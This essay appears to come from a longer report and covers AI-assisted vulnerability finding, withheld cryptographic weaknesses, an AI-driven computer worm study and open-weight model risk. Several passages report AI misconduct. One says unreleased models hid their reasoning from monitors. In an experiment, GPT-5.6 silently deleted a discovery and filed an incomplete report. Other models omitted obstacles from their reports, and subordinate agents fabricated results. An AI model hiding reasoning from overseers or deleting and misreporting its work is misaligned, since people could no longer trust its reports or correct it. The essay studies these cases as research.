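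In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's figures after nearly five months. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed ledger listed only 202. Claude had rated 91.5% of one group of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same group that way. Carlini and colleagues had reported much closer agreement, but with reviewers that Anthropic hired, and maintainers are better placed to know whether an attacker can reach a particular piece of code. For curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the count fell from five reported vulnerabilities to one.

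Some of the discrepancies may come from how Anthropic keeps its records. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a withdrawn entry may only have been edited, and that the company lowered its November totals after finding duplicates. Garrity, who still considers AI very useful for finding flaws, also found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other people can find these flaws independently, attackers probably can too, so a long queue of unreported flaws is dangerous even if Anthropic never leaks it.

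Simon Willison (2026) defended the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He admitted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he thought the danger was real and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. He quoted maintainers of Linux and curl who had already noticed that AI-written security reports had gone from mostly rubbish to mostly good.

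Exclusion is a more serious objection than publicity. The launch partners were ten large American companies and one foundation, and a hospital or small software firm had to wait or do without. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* describes the project as a commercial advantage for Anthropic ahead of its planned stock market listing. Anthropic could gain customers and still be right about the danger, but it was choosing which organisations could defend themselves with a product it would later sell to them. Starting with big suppliers made practical sense because one fix in a browser or operating system protects millions of people who never use the model. That argument is weaker for organisations that write their own software, because no supplier will fix that software for them.

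### Holding models back in November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article relied on more than two dozen sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) lists three options that employees were debating: keeping future models internal, selling narrower products with limited access, and no longer training more powerful models.

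These fears go beyond harmful use. *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (The News International, 2026) reports that the models were hard, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals but doesn't stop it from misbehaving inside the company, a point an Anthropic spokesperson also made to Axios, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

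On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). The release pause follows the same reasoning as in April, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it lacked adequate filters. The training delay addresses a danger that giving defenders early access can't reduce, because the danger comes from the model itself and begins before anyone outside the company can use it.

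## Cryptography: results published and results withheld in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei announced the release pause, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a group of methods the internet is adopting to protect data from future quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found the results, which included an attack on this kind of system. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had also found weaknesses in cryptography now in use while testing unreleased models, and that they would not publish their methods.

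### Public keys and hard problems

Two people who have never met can send each other secrets if each has a public key and a private key. Anyone can use a person's public key to scramble a message, but only that person's private key can unscramble it. The owner can also use the private key to make a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key. Browsers use this kind of cryptography to open secure web pages, so that eavesdroppers can't read the traffic and a fraudster's site can't pass for a bank's.

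The mathematics linking the two keys has to be easy to compute in one direction and very hard to reverse. RSA, a method from the 1970s, relies on multiplication. Suppose the keys' owner picks the prime numbers 11 and 17 and publishes their product, 187, together with the number 7. To send the message 3, a sender computes 3⁷ = 2,187, divides by 187 and sends the remainder, 130. The owner's private key is 23, and 130²³ divided by 187 leaves a remainder of 3, the original message. The owner used the two primes to find 23, since 7 × 23 is one more than (11 − 1) × (17 − 1). Anyone who can split 187 into 11 and 17 can find it too. Real RSA keys typically use primes of about 300 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to recover primes that large from their product.

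Elliptic-curve cryptography does the same job with shorter keys. The key's owner starts at an agreed point on a curve and applies a fixed rule a secret number of times to reach another point. Everyone can see both points, but working out the secret number from them is hard. For P-256, a widely used curve, the best published attack that runs on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

A large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly, though nobody has built one big enough. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines post-quantum cryptography as a family of algorithms designed to withstand such machines. They run on ordinary computers but rely on different problems. NIST, the American standards institute, has standardized several, including ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures.

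ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on lattices. SandboxAQ's *Quantum Cookie Cutting* describes a lattice as a repeating pattern of points in a space with any number of dimensions. Finding the lattice point nearest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions, where the lattice is a grid, but extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. The same difficulty appears in a set of equations if someone adds a small random error to each. School algebra can solve the exact equations, but combining the inexact ones also combines their errors, until the errors drown out the answer. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose regular patterns keep the keys short. Unstructured lattices need longer keys but give an attacker less regularity to exploit.

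### The attack that Anthropic published

Anthropic's main paper describes a quantum algorithm that exploits the regularity of structured lattices. The most useful outside account is *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. Anthropic gave drafts to several of its members and to the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication.

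The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so its running time grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks as the lattice problem gets bigger. An attack that takes 2ⁿ steps goes from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2⁵¹² when *n* doubles from 256 to 512. One that takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps goes only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. These formulas only illustrate the difference in growth. The algorithm's actual formula has other factors, which are enormous at the sizes people use.

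CIRG estimated how much computation the new method would need to attack the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short. It called this scale "galactic". The older attacks on the two standards are also far out of reach, but they need vastly less computation, so an attacker with a quantum computer would have no reason to use the new method.

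The new attack's advantage appears as *n*, the size of each structured block, increases, and the standards also don't increase *n* to gain security. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep it at 256 and add more blocks instead.

The paper still matters for the long term. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, and thinks the key question is whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. Anthropic wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using an ordinary computer. Reports of failed attacks help defenders decide what to trust and give attackers only a hint about where not to look.

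CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far less effort than the new attack requires. It advised organisations to choose the highest security level their applications can support, combine methods based on different mathematics, and design systems that can replace any one method quickly. It also wanted NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if they are less efficient. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, says NIST had already picked one backup built on different mathematics, HQC.

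Publication was the easier choice here because nobody could use the attack, and researchers can look for a better version of it, or for a better standard, before the whole world has moved to the current standards. Openness has helped lattice researchers before. In April 2024 a paper announced an even faster quantum attack on a central lattice problem, and two readers independently found an error that its author could not repair. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, quotes the author's note thanking them. Anthropic's papers came with proofs written for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, so readers had less need to look for that kind of error, but they still needed experts to work out what a correct proof meant for their own systems.

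The main danger of publishing was that people would misunderstand the result. An organisation that took the news to mean the new standards were broken might have wrongly stayed with RSA. That was a good reason to give the reviewers two weeks with the drafts, which let them publish their assessment on the same day as the papers.

### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The weaknesses have always been present in the underlying mathematics and did not come from programming errors. The companies said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, are not present in the post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

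The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to reveal and when. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They also said they were increasing safeguards on their models, including those for internal use, to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. A rival who knew the dates could estimate how capable a model it would need to find the same weaknesses.

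The companies published something close to the "bare insight" at one end of Shevlane and Dafoe's range, the knowledge that something can be done. This has some value to an attacker. A foreign intelligence agency now knows that at least two AI companies have searched for new attacks on deployed cryptography and succeeded, so it can put people and computers on the same search with more confidence. But the companies couldn't ask everyone to replace their cryptography years ahead of schedule without giving some reason.

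A company could also name the affected system without publishing the method. Suppose it found a weakness that affected only RSA with 1,024-bit keys, an obsolete size. Naming the system would then carry less risk, because anyone still using such keys could switch to longer ones without waiting for a new kind of cryptography. It would also let people check whether they still had any of these keys.

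The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld come closer to new harms than most of the cases so far. Voice cloning made an old fraud easier, but a previously unknown mathematical attack would make some messages readable for the first time. Intelligence agencies would probably gain the most from such an attack, because they record encrypted traffic on a large scale and employ people who could apply the method. There is no public evidence that anyone has used any of these attacks.

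### What governments told people to do

The US government had made the first official announcement on 2 December, when the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but called for a fast upgrade. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large companies endorsed the guidance the same day. Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography, told *Newsweek* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

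The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American systems, issued a separate, more urgent release. It told those responsible for the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their migration. According to Matishak and Martin, the agency also directs operators to find and remove several methods that some websites, software publishers and cryptocurrencies rely on. For systems that can't yet move, it suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

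On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk and critical systems. NIST was probably referring to the lattice papers when it expressed confidence. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) points out that NIST did not seem to address the private findings or say whether today's RSA and elliptic-curve standards were affected.

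British officials gave calmer advice. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) kept its existing dates and recommended a "measured approach" for most users, according to Reviery's *One December week of post-quantum statements, and what they leave out* (2026). The British and American messages are compatible, since the NSA was writing for military and classified networks, which most of the NCSC's readers don't run. But a company that read only headlines could easily have thought the NSA's instruction applied to everyone.

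### Guesses about the affected algorithms

Outsiders began trying to work out which algorithms were affected. Soghoian collected several of their theories, none of them confirmed:

- Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, studied the NSA's guidance and inferred that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
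- Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was "broken", and warned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people.

Prince gave advice on what to assume but did not identify the weakness. Valsorda's reasoning is plausible, but the NSA had not previously approved any of the flagged methods for national security systems, so the list may just repeat old policy. Schneier was relaying a report from someone the public can't question.

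Even if Schneier's source is right, the practical danger could be small, because cryptographers may call a method broken once someone finds an attack clearly faster than the best previously known. Suppose a new attack cut the work of breaking P-256 from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰. That would be a major advance, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to break one key. No outsider has published the actual number of steps, and it could be far lower.

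Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the government's advice and called the migration a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

The uncertainty also did harm. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value after the disclosure. Soghoian worries more about hasty upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take important systems down. That is a good argument for telling defenders more. A bank with thousands of systems to change could decide where to begin if it knew which algorithm was weakest, even without knowing the method.

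Naming the weaker system would also help attackers, by showing them where to search. It would help defenders less than it first appears, because they already have to replace both RSA and elliptic curves before large quantum computers arrive. Knowing which is weaker would change the order of that work more than the amount. Whether the name would help attackers or defenders more depends on how much of the search it would save an attacker, and only people who have seen the findings can judge that.

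### A remedy that takes years to install

By Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, cryptography lies between software and mechanical locks. An adequate remedy exists, and engineers can send much of it over the internet. But both ends of a connection have to support the new method, suppliers have to update their products, and some older equipment needs new hardware. Organisations often don't know where they use cryptography, so the first of six actions in the NSA's advisory is to find out.

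NIST settled its timetable in late October, in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST would deprecate, or discourage the use of, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030, and EconoTimes (2026) reports in *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* that it would disallow them after 2035. About five weeks later, NIST announced that it would soon publish a faster schedule.

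Commey's formula gives a rough idea of what secrecy could achieve over such periods. The table below applies the formula's baseline rate for sophisticated attackers, 0.95 per year, from 5 December 2026, as though no attacker had the findings on that date. In the table, a deadline given as a year means 31 December of that year.

| Who is moving | Target | Chance that a given attacker still has no substitute |
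|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, their own systems | First half of 2027 | 58% |
| Cloudflare, its own systems | 2027 | 36% |
| US agencies, secret keys for their most important systems | 2030 | 2% |
| UK organisations, highest priorities | 1 January 2031 | 2% |
| US agencies, signatures for the same important systems | 2031 | 1% |
| US agencies, everything else | 2035 | Under 0.1% |

Commey's rate is an assumption about AI capabilities in general, so the percentages could be badly wrong for difficult mathematics. At a tenth of the rate, the chance at the end of 2030 would be 68%. But unless rediscovery is very slow, withholding protects the organisations that move first much better than those on the government timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, brought their migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to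 finish earlier. Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027. Organisations with fewer engineers will find it hard to move as quickly.

The case for withholding the method is also stronger in cryptography than in ordinary software. Patching a program stops the attack on that copy, but moving to a new encryption system doesn't protect messages that attackers have already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. A method published in 2032 could still expose a medical record or diplomatic cable sent in 2026. This risk is also a reason to warn people early, because every month on the old system adds to the recordings. Signatures are a simpler problem, since a forged signature is of little use once computers stop accepting the old kind.

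### A first look for the NSA

The US National Security Agency (NSA) was also considering restrictions on the research itself, according to two anonymous sources in a Reuters report of 6 December, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They said the agency might require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses with AI, and require companies to give it a "first look" at significant code-breaking results. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

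The sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Google had effectively stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic had been waiting since October. Anthropic still published its lattice papers at the end of November, so it may have had those results before the pause, or the pause may not have covered them. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), Axios reported that same Sunday that the companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption, which may explain the agency's concern.

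The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, supports withholding findings when defenders need time but opposes stopping the search for more. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of threats to deployed systems. Goldwasser argues that modern cryptography became strong through decades of open attack and review, that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

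She is right that a pause in America leaves foreign researchers free to continue. It might still slow them if they learn from American work or use American models, and a delay would help while defenders migrate. But a pause also stops the companies from learning which other systems are weak, which they could still do if they only withheld a method they already have. One of the Reuters sources said the interruption had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a pause that long uses up most of the time American companies have to find a weakness first.

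Some evidence already suggests that rivals can find such weaknesses independently. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, although they haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. CIRG also mentions other recent attacks on structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers and build on a mathematical result from OpenAI. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role, saying that encryption is a special case because the state has a strong interest in it.

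That interest is why many cryptographers distrust the NSA. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, disclosed that the agency had subverted a NIST standard for generating random numbers, which made supposedly secure communications easy to decrypt. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, found that the disclosure made some governments and companies more eager to develop their own standards. A first look at the weaknesses would show the NSA how to read more of the communications it intercepts. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies did. If it did, other countries' code-breakers may have known too, and secrecy would now protect people from fewer attackers than the companies hope.

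The NSA's conduct in December is some evidence that it didn't want only to exploit the weaknesses, since it would then have had little reason to urge a faster move away from the older systems. But its most urgent advice was for the government's own networks, and it could protect those while still reading traffic on older systems elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell which motive came first because they can't see the findings.

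Security clearances would make outside review even harder. One Reuters source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. On 30 November, CIRG had asked the AI companies to share their findings with the cryptographic community, including what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had put into each. Under the proposed rules, the NSA would see any significant code-breaking results before that community did, and a laboratory that had paused its research would have no new results to share with either.

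## Academic papers and AI agents: what is left out of a report

University researchers also have to decide what to leave out, usually without advice from a security agency and with careers that depend on publishing. In June 2026, a team led from the University of Toronto posted *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). They showed that a computer worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to the next, can use a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it targets.

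Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by patching the flaws those attacks use. Even so, the NotPetya worm caused more than $10 billion in damage in 2017. The new worm is not limited to a fixed set of attacks. It also runs its language model on the computers it has taken over, so the attacker pays nothing for each further infection and no AI company can cut off the service.

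The team released the worm 15 times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, it took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. It read published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The model was an unmodified open-weight one from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Researchers in earlier studies had dismissed models of that size as too weak for this.

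The experiment tested whether such a worm could work at all. The team had planted at least one flaw in every machine, and none of the machines ran active defences, so the 62% is not an estimate for a real company.

### What the worm's makers held back

Before posting the paper, Guan and colleagues sought advice from several offices at their university and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. They say these conversations shaped how they contained the worm, what they published and who may have access to it.

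While building the worm, the researchers also left out features that would have helped it hide, because they could show that the threat was credible without them. This is safer than building a feature and then withholding it, since nobody can steal or leak a feature that doesn't exist.

The paper outlines the design but omits many details, and the team is withholding the code, settings and experimental data. The university is setting up a process for vetted researchers to request access. The team plans to release the test network and document its containment methods when the paper is formally published.

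By Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, the paper helps attackers most by showing that a small, free model is good enough. Redaction can't remove that finding, because it is also the warning to defenders. A competent criminal group that assumed it needed a stronger hosted model now has a reason to try, while a lone amateur still lacks a working program. No single patch fixes the problem, so defenders have to fix many ordinary weaknesses, separate parts of their networks and learn to detect such worms. This work is slow, which is a reason to warn them early. Publishing the warning without the program looks like the right choice, although the vetting process wasn't ready when the paper appeared, so other defenders had nothing to test their ideas against.

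### Reasons that age badly

Most papers about similar tools report fewer precautions. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025), an audit since updated to June 2026, examined 54 papers on AI agents for penetration testing, which means breaking into a computer system to find its weaknesses.

| What the paper reported | Share of 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Measures to protect the experiment itself | 91% |
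| Recognition that others could misuse the tool | 57% |
| Any advice for defenders | 31% |
| A concrete step against misuse | 15% |
| Code released to the public | 39% |
| Attack prompts published, but not the full code | 11% |
| Code withheld or restricted for security reasons | 7% |

The audit counts only what authors wrote down, and some may have taken precautions they didn't mention. It also can't include work that researchers decided not to publish.

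Researchers often defend publication by saying that the threat already exists, but this defence works only if attackers already have what is being published. Happe and his colleagues used it in *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), which tested whether language models could gain administrator rights on Linux machines. They reasoned that criminals were already using language models, so the threat could no longer be contained and defenders could only benefit. They released all their benchmarks, prototypes and logs. But a criminal who has a chatbot doesn't necessarily have a working hacking agent.

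Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, had better evidence for the same defence. They posted material about an invented concept on websites that AI search services often cite, and eight of ten services cited the material within a week. They then paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic, and one service cited the firm's posts within an hour. If anyone can buy the method for $14, explaining it gives an attacker very little. The team also told the affected parties, and a search service can change which sites it relies on.

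Guan and colleagues couldn't use this defence because they presented their worm as the first of its kind. But attackers were soon using AI agents too. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself, in July 2026, and an attack on Thailand's finance ministry that used an open-source agent framework. Neither was a worm, but they suggest that withholding the code delayed attackers by months rather than years.

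Authors have also often argued that their tools are too weak to be dangerous, which may be true at publication but no longer true a year later. The 2023 study found that models running on a user's own machine weren't good enough to gain administrator rights, but by 2026 the worm was running on such a model. Happe and Cito's own testing tool succeeded 16 to 25 times as often once newer models became available. A user can put a better model into an old tool without asking the person who wrote it. This is fairly direct evidence that growing capability can make research more dangerous after it is published, yet only two of the 54 papers warned that better models would increase the potential for abuse.

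Defenders do need measurements of how often an attack works and descriptions of what it looks like. For instance, the logs that the 2023 team released could help them tell an AI attacker from a human one. But measurements help only if defenders can act on them, and just 7% of the audited papers gave advice specific to AI attackers. Defenders also rarely need the whole tool to learn from the results.

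In 72% of the papers, the authors offered a different benefit, citing the shortage of human testers or the value of making security testing available to more people. A tool that takes little skill to use helps a small firm check its own systems, and for the same reason it helps an attacker who could not have broken in unaided. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the tool lowers the absorption capacity that both need.

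Withholding the tool is the strongest of these precautions and the least common. It mainly stops people who could run a program but not write one, and coding agents are weakening that protection. Withholding the tool also means other researchers have to take more of the results on trust.

### Whom to tell, and what conferences require

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can tell the company that makes it. The Partnership on AI, which brings together groups from across the field, points out that AI researchers often have nobody equivalent to notify. Faked video, for example, exploits human eyesight, so there is no manufacturer to tell. Asking around for the right person may itself reveal that the technology exists. Happe and colleagues see the same difficulty with hacking agents, because when an agent can attack many kinds of system, there is no single vendor to warn.

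In 17% of the audited papers, researchers had bypassed a language model's safeguards. None of them reported telling the model's provider, even though the provider was the obvious party to notify.

The Partnership on AI has issued six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. Its accompanying guidance gives researchers alternatives to immediate release. They can wait until protections are ready, announce a release date in advance, or hold a result until some event occurs, such as another group coming close to the same discovery. That example reflects counterfactual possession, the idea that withholding a result prevents less harm if others would soon have it anyway.

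The guidance discusses how research leaders could use internal reviews that pass low-risk work quickly and examine the rest carefully. It also discusses whether conferences should ask authors to describe possible harms, perhaps in a confidential document, because a public list could give criminals ideas. The Partnership on AI admits that under such systems a cautious researcher may lose credit for a discovery, and a company may justify keeping trade secrets as a safety measure.

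In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring authors to consider the good and bad social effects of their work. Security conferences now require more. USENIX Security's 2026 rules require an ethics section that identifies who could be affected, weighs the harms and explains the decision to go ahead. Authors must also list their precautions or, if they took none, the risks that remain. The conference can reject a paper that doesn't meet these requirements.

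There is little evidence yet that these statements change what people publish. Most of the audited papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit is mainly a baseline for later comparison. It does suggest that asking for a statement is not enough, because 68% of the papers discussed ethics in some form but only 15% reported a concrete step against misuse. Only four of the 54 explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision. Guan and colleagues followed USENIX's format and removed a good deal from their paper, but they had already approached their government and might well have removed the material without the rule.

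### A model that deletes its discovery

Conference rules assume authors know what their research found. If an AI agent did the research, they may know only what it put in its report.

Kezin, hronir and Chua published an experiment on this problem in *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer* (13 November 2026). They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent, that it had made and verified a discovery, and that no human could make the same discovery in a lifetime. In the scenario, the model had to report to an organisation whose reports often leaked to the military, and it could send no other message.

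Each prompt contained one main finding and two or three additional ones, all from mathematics, biology or physics. The researchers used eight main findings in each field, five of them dual-use, for a total of 15 dual-use findings. One was a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. The prompts never described a finding as dangerous, so the models had to identify any danger without being told.

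GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the episodes, it also deleted the result without telling anyone. If both figures cover the same episodes, in about 36% it omitted the finding from its report but left the result where a person could still find it. In one mathematics episode, it erased the only copy of the factoring proof, then sent a report that covered only the routine results. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted anything and always disclosed it when they did.

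The scenario strongly favours withholding. If no human could repeat the discovery, the rediscovery rate in Commey's formula is close to zero and secrecy could last indefinitely. Real researchers never have that assurance, and Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in deployed cryptography within the same period. The model also had no safe person to tell. The experiment shows how GPT-5.6 tends to act in an extreme, artificial situation, and it could withhold findings far less often in ordinary research.

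### The cost of an empty report

The two companies withheld their methods but warned the public. GPT-5.6 withheld the warning as well, so people who relied on its report would have kept using RSA, with no reason to replace it quickly. Leo Szilard, the physicist who worked out in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, also withheld his idea, but he recorded it in a secret patent. The patent kept the idea available for later use, which is impossible once the only copy has been deleted.

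Silent omission also makes honest reports less valuable. Suppose a company has an agent examine 100 encryption systems, ten of which have a weakness it can find. If the agent hid 93% of its discoveries, about 99 reports would be clean, and about nine of those would be for systems with a weakness. A reader who initially thought a particular system had a 10% chance of being weak would still put the chance at about 9.4% after reading a clean report. CIRG's request for records of which systems AI models have failed to break would then be worse than useless, because the most serious successes would be listed as failures.

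Readers also can't easily tell why a report leaves something out. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A gap in a report could reflect concern about weapons or an attempt to make unfinished work look finished.

### Who should decide

The best argument for letting the model decide what to leave out of a report is that its employer may be the danger. If an organisation's reports really do leak to an army, telling the organisation about a weapon effectively gives the army that weapon. Many people would admire a human scientist who refused to report the weapon.

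But the model is badly placed to judge most of the factors that matter. It has no information on how close rivals are, whether a remedy exists or how quickly defenders could install it. It also has to rely on its prompt, so an attacker who could insert a false claim about leaks might get it to destroy results that defenders need. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of this dependence when they asked three models to remove sensitive details from cyberattack reports. The models followed whichever goal the prompt gave them, privacy or usefulness, but did not judge what would keep the report useful to its readers, so an analyst still had to review the result. A model's habit also affects every laboratory that uses it, whereas individual scientists differ in their scruples.

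A more defensible rule would let a model decline to write out a dangerous method, but require it to keep the result and tell a responsible person that it has left something out. Even that notice would reveal that there is something to find, but the risk seems worth taking because people could then overrule a bad decision. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a committee for such decisions, with the principal investigator, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study and at least one outside expert. Such a committee could judge a model's discovery as well as a person's, if someone tells it the discovery exists.

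Some researchers already have a person check an agent's results before publishing them. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes discoveries that Claude agents made in several technical fields. Its human author chose the problems, checked every reported number and took responsibility for the results, and no agent posted any of them. This is a good safeguard against false claims but a weaker one against omissions, because a person can check only the numbers that the agent reports.

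Having other agents check a report has a similar limit. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times. The supervising agent had been told to double-check their work and caught all five. But a supervisor that shares its subordinates' scruples might approve of them deleting material from a report. People may not have time to check everything themselves, since *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects that ethics boards may face many more proposals once AI systems write them.

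The worm in Guan and colleagues' experiment sometimes rewrote its own code after an attack failed, so the researchers put every containment control outside the machines it could reach. A laboratory could likewise keep copies of its agents' working files where the agents can't alter or delete them. An agent could still leave a discovery out of its report, but a person who became suspicious could check the copies.

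## Open-weight models: whom withholding delays

The Toronto worm ran on an open-weight model that anyone could download and no company could switch off. Whether withholding such a model's weights prevents harm depends on whom it delays. An intelligence agency may find a similar model elsewhere within months. A hospital's small security team may take longer, and a teenager looking to cause trouble may never find one.

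### gpt-oss and the worst case

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, the larger of which runs on a single high-end graphics processor. Developers had usually judged the danger of an open model by how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a determined attacker would change the model first, so they tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could before its release.

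They imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. First they trained gpt-oss further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. Then they gave it a web browser and trained it on biology material, including laboratory instructions with deliberate mistakes for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

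Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. The extra hacking training barely helped. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of them.

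OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that before the release, the company asked whether attackers could raise the model to a level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that attackers could not. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

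This check was more demanding than OpenAI's for GPT-2 because the company had a stated level of danger to test against. The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, since Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same extra training. But the researchers also had little training data and used simple tools, so a patient attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

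### Kimi K3 and the government tests

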